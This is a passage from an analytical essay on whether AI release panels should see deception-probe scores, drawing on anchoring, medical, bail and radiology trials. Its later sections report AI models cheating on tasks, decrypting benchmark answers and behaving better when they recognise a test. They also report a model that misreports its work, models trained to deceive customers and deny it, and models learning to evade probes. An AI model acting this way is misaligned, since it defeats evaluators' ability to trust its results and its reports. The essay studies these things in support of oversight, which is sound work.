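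A simpler explanation is that people take the number as a hint. Someone who asks whether a car is worth more or less than $10,000 probably thinks $10,000 is a reasonable guess. This doesn't explain anchoring on dice rolls, but it probably explains part of the effect when the number comes from a prosecutor or a safety team. Bystranowski and colleagues think selective accessibility and scale distortion may each account for some kinds of anchoring.

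### How far a person should move

As with forensic evidence, people can be right to move towards an informative number. A panel, for example, is right to go from 10% to 67% after a flag from the 90%/5% probe. To show that people moved too far, researchers need either a number that deserves no weight, like the dice rolls, or a way to calculate how much weight the number deserves.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a formula from the economist David Grether for the calculation. In terms of odds, it is

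final odds = (likelihood ratio)ᵇ × (own odds)ᵈ.

"Own odds" are the odds a person would give without the signal. Someone who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1, which gives the usual rule of multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. If d is 1, a value of b above 1 means that the person overweights the signal, and a value below 1 means that they underweight it. For a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 and a starting estimate of 10%, the results are:

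| b | Estimate after the flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 89% |

The panel member who reads every flag as a 90% chance of danger therefore has a b of about 1.5. To estimate b for a real panel, a company would need a reliable likelihood ratio and members' estimates both with and without the score.

Researchers can also check whether decisions get worse. By Good's theorem, professionals who do worse with a free signal on some identifiable kind of case must be misusing it. This check requires an accurate record of the right answers, which most of the trials below lack.

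### Oxygen readings and heart traces

The clearest evidence that a displayed number can change a professional's decision comes from a children's emergency department in Toronto. *Effect of Oximetry on Hospitalization in Bronchiolitis* (Schuh, Freedman and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of 213 infants with mild to moderate bronchiolitis, a common lung infection. A pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the skin, measured each infant's blood oxygen level. For about half the infants, chosen at random, the researchers altered the display to read three percentage points too high, and the doctors didn't know which.

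Within 72 hours, 41% of the infants with true readings had been admitted to hospital or received more than six hours of active care, compared with 25% of those with raised readings. Raising the displayed reading by three points therefore changed the care of about one infant in six. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the gap between the groups disappeared after adjustment for the displayed reading, which suggests that the displayed number caused the gap.

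The trial doesn't by itself show that the doctors gave the reading too much weight. They had good reason to trust the oximeter, and a doctor who weighed its reading correctly would also admit fewer infants if it read too high. The evidence for overweighting is that the infants with raised readings seemed to do no worse. Fifteen of the 105 made an unplanned return visit, compared with 23 of the 108 in the other group, and no child in either group needed intensive care. If the extra admissions in the other group brought no benefit, the doctors were probably admitting infants whose readings didn't justify admission.

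But 105 infants are too few to rule out rare harm. Even with none of them admitted to intensive care, the true admission rate could be almost 3%. A release panel has the same problem on a larger scale, because the outcome it most wants to avoid may be very rare and very bad.

The trial also compared a true number with a false one, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with no number. *Intermittent vs Continuous Pulse Oximetry in Hospitalized Infants With Stabilized Bronchiolitis* (Mahant, Wahi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing that. It assigned 229 infants already in hospital to either continuous monitoring or a check every four hours. The median stay was 25.4 hours with continuous monitoring and 27.6 hours with checks, a difference that could easily be chance. Continuous monitoring therefore didn't measurably lengthen stays, although it catches more brief dips in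 oxygen, which might have led doctors to keep infants longer. Only one infant in the intermittent group and two in the continuous group moved to intensive care.

Nurses preferred the intermittent checks, rating them 8.6 out of 10 compared with 7.1 for continuous monitoring. A follow-up analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of Intermittent vs Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in Infants*, found similar costs. So withholding most of the readings did no detectable harm, but it didn't get infants home sooner, possibly because both groups had the same target, an oxygen level of at least 90%, which gave staff less freedom to react to each dip. The infants had also already stabilized, which left fewer decisions for the monitor to affect.

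Trials of electronic fetal monitoring, which records a baby's heartbeat continuously during labour, were much larger. A 2017 Cochrane review by Zarko Alfirevic and colleagues combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women, mostly comparing continuous monitoring with listening to the heartbeat at intervals. Caesarean births were about 60% more common with continuous monitoring. Seizures in newborns were half as common, but there was no clear difference in deaths or cerebral palsy. Whether continuous monitoring made care worse depends on how many caesareans one would accept to prevent a seizure, although people often cite these trials as proof that a monitor can do so.

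### Judges and risk scores

American courts have run similar experiments with a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Local rules then turn the predictions into a recommendation.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties that randomised whether the judge saw the tool's score. The judges were generally harsher than the tool. They set cash bail where the tool would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% of all cases with it. Among only the cases in which the tool favoured release, judges released about 20% of defendants without the score and 28% with it. When the tool recommended against release, they released about 15% or 16% either way.

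The score changed some decisions, but the judges still rejected its advice to release in more than 70% of cases. Whether those changes were improvements depends on values as well as facts. Imai and colleagues found that the more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing the score. They also point out that the tool predicts only what will happen if the judge releases someone, and bail might do nothing to stop a high-risk defendant. Similarly, a deception probe's flag may be good evidence that a model is dangerous, but the panel still can't learn from it whether a month's delay would make the model any safer.

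*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an earlier trial of the same tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, that found little overall effect on decisions. One explanation is that the judge there held a hearing, while the Utah judges decided from paper files. A Utah file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal records the judge chose to look up. People with less evidence of their own have more reason to rely on a score. But the Wisconsin trial had only one judge, who may have been unusually unwilling to change decisions in response to a score.

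The design may also have reduced the effect. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, note that the Wisconsin judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time, but come to rely on it if it were always shown. Raji and Liu model two other ways one case can affect the next. Judges may stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, or lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes.

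This complicates the trial suggested earlier, in which panel members see the score in half of their practice cases. They might react differently if the company showed every score. Giving some members the score in all their cases and others in none would be safer, but it would require more people.

Scores can also have unintended effects. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that higher risk scores in Virginia led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time, and public safety didn't improve as expected. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a recommended default and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black. A company that measures only how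 closely its panel follows a score would miss problems like these.

### Admissions officers

Lee and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments themselves, on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate, and they randomly chose which one supplied the score. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, by about two points on average, so many applicants got a better or worse score by chance.

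Which score the officers saw made little difference. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects. If the officers had been anchoring strongly on the score, applicants whose higher score was shown should have done clearly better.

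The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiment can't rule out an increase of about one percentage point in the admission rate. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when it showed the lower score, so an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the officers may have ignored the score, or may have used it but recognized that a difference of a point or two didn't matter. Using it that way would be excellent judgment. Ignoring it might be too, because the models predicted the university's own past decisions from much of the same material the officers were reading, so the score added little for anyone who had read the file. The experiment had no group without a score, so it can't show whether having one changed anything.

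A deception probe would probably add more, because panel members can't read a model's activations for themselves.

### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. Combining its predictions perfectly with a radiologist's own reading would have raised the AUROC to 0.88.

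The predictions nevertheless failed to improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Confident predictions that a patient didn't have a condition improved their accuracy, but uncertain predictions reduced it, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The clinical history, by contrast, improved their accuracy slightly but significantly.

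Two mistakes best explain the pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent even though both were based on the same X-ray. Part of the AI's output therefore repeated what the radiologist had already seen and taken into account.

Underweighting alone can't make a signal harmful, as the earlier argument about sceptical panels showed, and Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result. But the second mistake can do harm even when people think they are being cautious. Suppose a panel has read the testers' report and puts the probability of danger at 10%. The probe then flags the model, largely because of the same transcripts that worried the testers. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 on its own but only 2 for someone who has read the report, so it should raise the estimate to 18%. A sceptical panel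 that uses b = 0.5 but ignores the overlap will raise it to 32%. If its threshold is 20%, it will hold a system that it should release, while believing that it has discounted the probe heavily.

So a gatekeeper can't conclude that showing a score is harmless just because the panel distrusts probes. The staff would also have to estimate how much the score adds to the reports members have already read, and give them that figure instead of the probe's standalone likelihood ratio.

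Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide the work if radiologists kept making these mistakes. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and that few should go to a radiologist who sees it. This is the strongest support for withholding among the studies of professionals. Better training could reverse the conclusion, because many more cases should go to radiologists who see the prediction if they combine the evidence correctly.

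Companies have reasons to be cautious about copying the policy. The "right answers" were the averaged opinions of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The hospital's rule would also depend on the AI's prediction, so a missing prediction would itself be a clue. Few companies would let a probe approve a release by itself, so most would lose one of the hospital's two main options.

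The radiologists had already seen the AI's performance figures and 50 example cases, and had passed a comprehension test. This is discouraging for a company that hopes a short briefing will fix its panel's mistakes, although the training didn't specifically warn about overlap. Payments for accuracy also made no significant difference.

### When a clear result is wrong

Radiologists looking for cancer seem most at risk of error when an AI system finds nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study by Adnan Taib and colleagues with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed something. On those 14, radiologists working alone had a sensitivity of 71%, compared with 39% for those using the AI. Those using the AI also looked around the image slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second rather than 0.47.

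Even a perfect user of a good system would show part of this drop, because the researchers picked these cases for the AI's errors. The eye movements are better evidence of a mistake, because they suggest that the radiologists were searching less as well as weighing the AI's result. That would be displacement, though the difference was small.

False alarms did less damage. In 14 cases where the AI wrongly marked something, the radiologists who used it cleared 39% correctly, compared with 21% for those working alone. Checking a marked spot is easier than searching everywhere after being told there is nothing to find. Similarly, a release panel can read the transcripts that a probe flagged, but it can't easily read all the others.

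Trust also changes with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Individual rejection rates ranged from almost none to about half.

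The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. When radiologists had overruled the AI to diagnose a clot, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the AI and the radiologists. This favours the AI but doesn't prove that the radiologists were wrong, because treatment can dissolve a clot and doctors don't choose at random whom to scan again. A company whose panel accepted more flags each year would face the same uncertainty unless it also tracked how many flags were right.

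### What makes distortion more likely

None of these trials varied all the likely causes, so most of the evidence about those causes comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

**A visible cutoff** seems to matter. Doctors commonly use an oxygen level somewhere between 90% and 95% as one criterion for hospital admission, so a three-point difference could move an infant across the cutoff. The Utah judges saw an explicit recommendation. The admissions officers saw a score with no cutoff, which the university had described as a rough guide to where to focus their attention, and they hardly reacted to changes in it.

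The pathology study described earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions*, shows how a cutoff can turn a small shift into a wrong decision. The 28 experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one common kind of DNA test. With the AI, the experts' estimates moved from the correct side of that cutoff to the wrong side 38 times, and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times. Their estimates improved on average, but their decisions at the cutoff got slightly worse. The numbers are small, and some experts would have changed their minds after two weeks without any advice, so this is only weak evidence. It is still a good reason for a company to test its panel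 on decisions as well as on probabilities.

The evidence on **time pressure** is more direct, because the same study had experts work both with and without a ten-second countdown, in random order. In the statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Harmful switches were equally common in both conditions, at 19 out of 280, but the errors in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points with the countdown. Earlier studies of time pressure disagree, and a ten-second countdown is a poor substitute for the pressure of a launch date. Still, a panel that has an hour for a decision that needs a week will be tempted to rely on whatever it can read fastest.

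The Utah and Wisconsin trials suggest that a displayed number moves people further when their own evidence is weak, but this isn't always a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that a condition was absent. The main danger for people with little evidence is that they can't tell when the signal is wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the computer had displayed an incorrect one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could do this because they knew other things about the family. Panel members who know nothing about a model's honesty except its probe score would have nothing to check that score against.

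Experience helps a little in some studies. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. Experts who felt surer of their answers with the AI had also relied on it more, so a chair who asks members whether they feel comfortable with their decision may get the most confident answers from those who relied most on the score.

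A company could measure this distortion by adapting the Toronto trial. Staff would take practice cases with known answers, raise the displayed probe score by a fixed amount in a random half, and see how often the panel's decision changed. Panel members would agree beforehand to be shown some false scores and would learn afterwards which ones were false. If the panel often reversed its decision after a change too small to matter to someone using the score correctly, the company would have evidence that the score distorts its own panel's decisions. If the decisions hardly changed, the company would still need to find out whether the panel was handling small differences sensibly or ignoring the probe.

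## Whether the stated reliability of a probe or evaluation holds in a new case

The worked examples have mostly taken the probe's 90% hit rate and 5% false positive rate as given. Recent papers on deception probes show how much such rates can change when a probe is used on cases unlike those in its test set.

### What recent tests of probes found

Zhang and colleagues also used AgentDecept, the set of everyday computer tasks in which one model forged a return label, to test probes. Gemini's activations aren't public, so they fed transcripts of its runs to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. One probe was trained to detect falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts. It scored every token Gemini had written, and the highest score became the run's score.

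The test had 37 runs with a falsification and 295 without. The probe's AUROC was 0.979 out of a possible 1. It caught all 37 falsifications at a cut-off meant to allow 5% false positives, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. With so few falsifications, the true catch rate at the 2% cut-off could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

Another problem is that the hit rates are for whole runs, while the false positive rates are for single turns. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If each turn of an honest run had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 28% of honest 16-turn runs (1 − 0.98¹⁶) would contain at least one.

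| False positive rate per turn | Hit rate per run | Likelihood ratio if that rate held for whole runs | Likelihood ratio with 16 independent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 100% | 20 | 1.8 |

False alarms probably cluster in the same few runs, so the true ratios should lie in the wide range between the last two columns. At a base rate of 10%, a flag with a ratio of 28 raises the probability of deception to 76%, while a flag with a ratio of 2.1 raises it to 19%.

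Natarajan and colleagues tested one probe on different kinds of deception. They gave the model Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under two instructions, to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. On ten other datasets, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

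They then wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best all-round probe had an average AUROC of 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again only 45% of the time.

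By contrast, probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The model and the type of classifier were the same, so most of the fall from nearly perfect to mediocre came from changing the examples.

Newer probes do better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 152,980 transcripts and tested them on agents secretly instructed to carry out a side task the user hadn't asked for. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of such tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors, which are language models that read an agent's actions but not its reasoning.

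Those gaps are tiny, but the difference was large at a 1% false positive rate. On one of the three biggest agents, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than the main text monitor did. Monitors from some leading commercial developers did worse than they might have because their providers blocked many of the requests. The test tasks were very different from the training transcripts, so this is good evidence that a probe can still work well in new cases, but weaker evidence that a particular error rate will hold.

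### Why the figures fail to carry over

A new model may behave in ways the test set didn't cover. The general-purpose probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested often flagged fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model told to play a company spokesperson and protect Boeing's reputation. The researchers suspect that the probe classifies telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on outright lies classified the same answer correctly.

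A probe that works on a model in one situation can fail on the same model in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, at a 2% false positive rate, when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2% of the same denials when it identified the user as being on the free tier. One explanation is that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it deals with free-tier users. If so, the probe was arguably right not to flag the denials, but a panel that saw only free-tier tests would still have approved a model that misleads paying customers.

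That example also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as deception. A probe can be no more accurate than the labels researchers use to test it. In AgentDecept, the AI model Gemini 3.8 Flash judged three times whether each run was deceptive, and it reached no firm verdict on about 15% of the runs from one of the nine models. Some of the runs it judged were its own. *Telling FIBS* avoids some of this difficulty by covering only statements that a model believes to be false. Its probes therefore don't target true but misleading answers, which a release panel would surely want to know about.

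Small labelling errors matter a great deal when the target false positive rate is low. An AI check of the FIBS training data found that about 0.74% of the labels were wrong. If 0.74% of the "honest" examples in a test set were really lies, a perfect probe would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.74%, and a developer aiming for 1% could hardly distinguish that probe from a mediocre one.

Cut-offs cause the most practical trouble. In the side-task tests, the researchers used the harmless steps in each test to set its cut-off, so that exactly 1% of them scored above it. An operator has to choose the cut-off before new cases arrive, and honest behaviour in those cases may score higher, which would push the false-positive rate above 1%.

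*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probe's false positive rate can rise when the probe is used on data unlike its training data. At a hit rate of 90%, a probe trained and tested on the same kind of conversation wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. When the probe was trained on a different dataset, its false positive rate rose above 30% for one family of models. A probe trained on other models' answers sometimes flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the model it was tested on. With a hit rate of 90%, a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 30% reduces the likelihood ratio of a flag from 18 to 3.

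### When a model recognizes the test

New kinds of behaviour, uncertain labels and badly chosen cut-offs can also make evaluations unreliable. Evaluations have the further problem of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a clear case on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. This made it look better at searching than it was. In a safety test, recognising the test could let a dangerous model look safe.

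The simplest way to measure test awareness is to count how often a model says it may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports significantly more such comments than from earlier models. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition in the activations. It found that Claude Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural audit. A panel would most want an honest result in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy and discovering unethical information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the share was highest in those scenarios.

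For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations link awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. As cheema reports, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because it counts transcripts in which the model merely considered the possibility.)

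It would be a mistake to discount a good result by 43%. The choice that awareness influenced may have been a refusal that the model would have made anyway. The panel needs a different number, which is the share of dangerous models that would recognize the test and behave well because of it. Suppose an evaluation catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognize it and none of those that do, and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. At a base rate of 10%, a clean result means the following:

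| Dangerous models that recognize the test and behave | Hit rate | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.2% |
| A quarter | 67.5% | 3.7% |
| Half | 45% | 6.0% |
| All | 0% | 10.5% |

At the panel's earlier threshold of 4.8%, a clean result is no longer good enough if more than about 36% of dangerous models would recognize the test. A bad result loses much less of its value, because a model that recognizes a test and misbehaves anyway is, if anything, more worrying than one that didn't notice.

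Nobody knows the true share, but two kinds of experiment provide evidence about it. In one, researchers find the pattern of activations that represents "this is a test", suppress it and run the audit again. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. The effects on other evaluations were limited. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, results for Mythos Preview were similar, and even with suppression it misbehaved less than earlier models.

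Anthropic offered two explanations for the Opus result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployments than the audit suggests, or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse. In the second case, suppression removed a safeguard that would also work in real use. The small effects elsewhere are only mildly reassuring, because suppression reduced the model's comments about being in a test much more than it reduced its unstated awareness.

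The other kind of experiment changes what the model sees. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%.

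This is a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but it measures what the system card leaves out. A tester who used only the labelled version would have seen a fifth of the cheating. Grading was also difficult. At first peralice thought the automated graders were raising false alarms, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded honest, but then found that the numbers in that account differed from the ones in the model's code.

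Checking for this kind of behaviour by reading a model's reasoning may be getting harder. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 ranks it among the most capable models tested at controlling what its reasoning shows and at completing covert tasks undetected.

### When training rewards a low score

A developer can also ruin a good signal by training on it. In preference learning, a common training method, labellers choose which of two answers they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices, and training then pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated two labellers, one careful and the other cheap and easy to fool. Answers that a probe flagged went to the careful labeller, and the rest went to the cheap one. A lie that the probe flagged beat a truthful answer about 12% of the time, compared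 with about 73% for a lie that it missed.

Training with a probe that caught at least 90% of lies produced mostly honest models at every size tested, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Weaker probes left more deception. Even at a hit rate of 99%, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest model and 14% from the largest.

The hit rate matters so much because the reward model can learn which kinds of lie get through, and a better probe leaves it fewer examples to learn from. The average odds don't explain the hit rate's importance, because they favor honesty even when the rate is lower. If the probe catches a share *h* of lies, a lie beats the truth with probability 0.12*h* + 0.73(1 − *h*), which is 18% when *h* is 90% and 36% when *h* is 60%.

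After a model has been trained with a probe, an answer that omits important information can score lower than a truthful one. In one test prompt, an activist asks an AI assistant how her protest is going, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. One trained version of a 70-billion-parameter model told her about the leak, and the probe gave that answer a score of 0.0043. Another version, trained with a weaker probe, talked vaguely about police patrols and counterprotesters and left out the leak. That answer scored 0.0009.

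These conditions were fairly mild, because the probe's score was used only to decide who labelled an answer, and the training kept each model close to its starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to evade a probe when training penalized its score directly, unless the training tightly enough limited how far the model could change. When other researchers penalized suspicious reasoning, their models hid it.

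Staff can have a similar effect without putting the score into the training. Take the 90%/5% probe and 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. The probe flags 90 of the dangerous systems and 45 of the safe ones. Suppose the staff retrain every flagged system until it comes up clear, and the retraining makes half of the 90 safe, while the other half stay dangerous but no longer trigger the probe. All 1,000 systems now have clear results, and 55 are dangerous. The panel thinks a clear result means a 1.2% chance of danger, but the true figure is 5.5%.

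The retraining made 45 systems safer, but a panel that trusts the clear results will release every system, with an average loss of 5.5 per system. If the staff had never seen the scores, the panel would have held the flagged systems, with an average loss of 1.225. At these values, showing the staff the scores is better only if at most about one in 40 of the retrained dangerous systems has merely learned to avoid the probe. This ignores the possibility of repairing the held systems another way, which would strengthen the case for keeping the scores from the staff.

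A company has to choose between using a probe to repair a model and using it to judge one. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's compromise was to have staff review the worst transcripts but never train on the scores. Another option is to give the training staff one probe and keep a different one for the panel, but the second would have to be very different from the first. Natarajan and colleagues found that their probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds of deception gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, so a model that learned to avoid detection by one might well avoid detection by the rest.

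### The known rate of error

Under *Daubert*, judges may consider a method's error rate, and Rule 702 also requires that the expert applied the method reliably to the case at hand. Anyone stating a probe's error rate has to specify the cut-off, the kind of case, and whether the rate is for a single turn or a whole run.

Suppose the AgentDecept probe gives a clear result at the 2% cut-off and the base rate of deception is 10%. If 2% is the false positive rate for whole runs, the probability of deception falls to 4.7%. If the rate for whole runs is 28%, the probability falls only to 6.2%. If the panel treats deception as the danger in question, its 4.8% threshold lies between these two results, so quoting an accurate "2%" without saying whether it applies to whole runs could change the decision.

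Staff can measure a probe's false positive rate on the new model if they can collect runs that they have good reason to think are honest. If the probe raises no false alarm in 300 independent honest runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% per run. The hit rate is harder to measure. About 35 deceptive runs would be enough to estimate a hit rate near 90% to within 10 points, but staff may not know of any deceptive runs from the new model. They would then have to train a copy of it to lie, and the copy's lies may be easier to detect than the model's own. The hit rate may therefore be partly a guess even when the false positive rate has been measured. The estimated hit rate should be much lower if training staff have used the probe's score to fix the model.

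A failed evaluation is easier to verify than a passed one. When a model fails, staff can read the transcript to check whether it did what the grader reported. When it passes, the error rate depends on how many dangerous models would have recognized the test, which no one has measured. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". In the example above, a clean result could be reported only as a probability of danger between 1.2% and 10.5%, which is no more helpful than the range the justices faced over the polygraph.

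A company can narrow that range by repeating peralice's comparison on its own evaluations, with and without a line that identifies the test as a test. If the model behaves the same either way, its behavior may not depend on whether it is being tested, which would make the clean result more trustworthy. But it may instead have recognized the test both times, in which case the comparison is uninformative. To distinguish these explanations, staff would have to probe the activations for test awareness in the version without the line, and that probe has its own error rate.

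## Who would do the withholding: companies, evaluators and regulators

When nobody can state a probe's error rates with confidence, someone still has to decide whether the panel should see the score. A judge makes this kind of decision in court and gains nothing from either verdict. An AI company would probably leave it to an employee, even though the company earns money from a release and loses money from a delay. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer who makes Anthropic's final decision on a new model's risk, is also one of the company's founders. He may well judge risks fairly, but no court would let a founder decide which evidence a jury hears about his own company.

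### The gatekeeper's stake

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In Xu's model, the company is the principal and its panel is the agent, which knows more than the company and has different goals. When a company reports to a regulator, the company is the agent, and it controls the evidence the regulator would need to check its work.

Take the 90%/5% probe at a base rate of 1%, where a flag raises the probability of danger to 15%. Releasing a dangerous system costs 100 in total, but suppose the company bears only 20 of that because most of the victims are strangers. It bears the whole cost of 5 for holding back a safe system. For a flagged system, the expected costs are:

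| | Cost to the company | Total cost, company included |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 3.08 | 15.38 |
| Hold | 4.23 | 4.23 |

The company would rather release the system, although the total cost is much lower if it doesn't. A regulator that cares about the total cost has a threshold of 4.8%. It will stop the release if it sees the flag, but otherwise its estimate of the risk stays at 1% and it will allow the release. Hiding the flag saves the company 1.15 and raises the total cost by 11.15.

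The company would also have a respectable excuse for hiding the flag. If the regulator reads every flag as a 90% chance of danger when the actual chance is 15%, then at this base rate hiding the flag makes the regulator's belief more accurate, which fits Goldman's principle. But the misreading does no harm here, because both figures are above the threshold. Ahlstrom-Vij's alignment condition would rule out withholding the flag, since the practical reasons favour showing it. An outsider who hears only the company's stated reason cannot apply that condition.

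Evaluators and regulators also have interests that could bias them. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to study its next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. A regulator probably gets more blame for a disaster than for a needless delay, so its staff might prefer that decision makers never see a reassuring result. These biases are less direct than a company's, and they partly oppose each other.

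### What suspicion costs

Withholding also affects people who never see the signal. Suppose a company says only that its deception testing raised no concerns. If outsiders are sure that it would have reported a flag, they can treat the statement as a clear result. If they think it might have hidden one, they should trust the statement less. With the same probe at a base rate of 10%, the probability of danger after such a statement is:

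| Chance that the company would hide a flag | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 10% |

The statement is no longer good enough for a cautious outsider, with a threshold of 4.8%, once the outsider puts the chance of hiding above about 37%, whether or not the company has ever hidden anything. Outsiders who catch one developer hiding a flag may also raise their estimate for all developers, and honest developers then lose some of the benefit of their clear results.

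Outsiders would doubt a company's clear results more because it hid the practice of withholding probe scores than because it withheld them. If the company announced that its release panel doesn't see the scores, and sent every score to a regulator, outsiders would have no more reason than before to doubt those results.

### From test results to "somewhat unlikely"

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most detailed public example of how a developer turns test results into a judgement about danger. The first, published in February 2026, covered all the company's models, including those it runs only internally. Anthropic planned to publish another every three to six months. The second came out on August 14 and describes the situation as of July 15.

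One part of the August report deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself out of the company's control. It divides misalignment into three kinds. The company may already know about it. It may be unknown and pervasive, so that it would show up across a broad range of situations. Or it may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. As Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the expected harm from each kind is the product of three factors:

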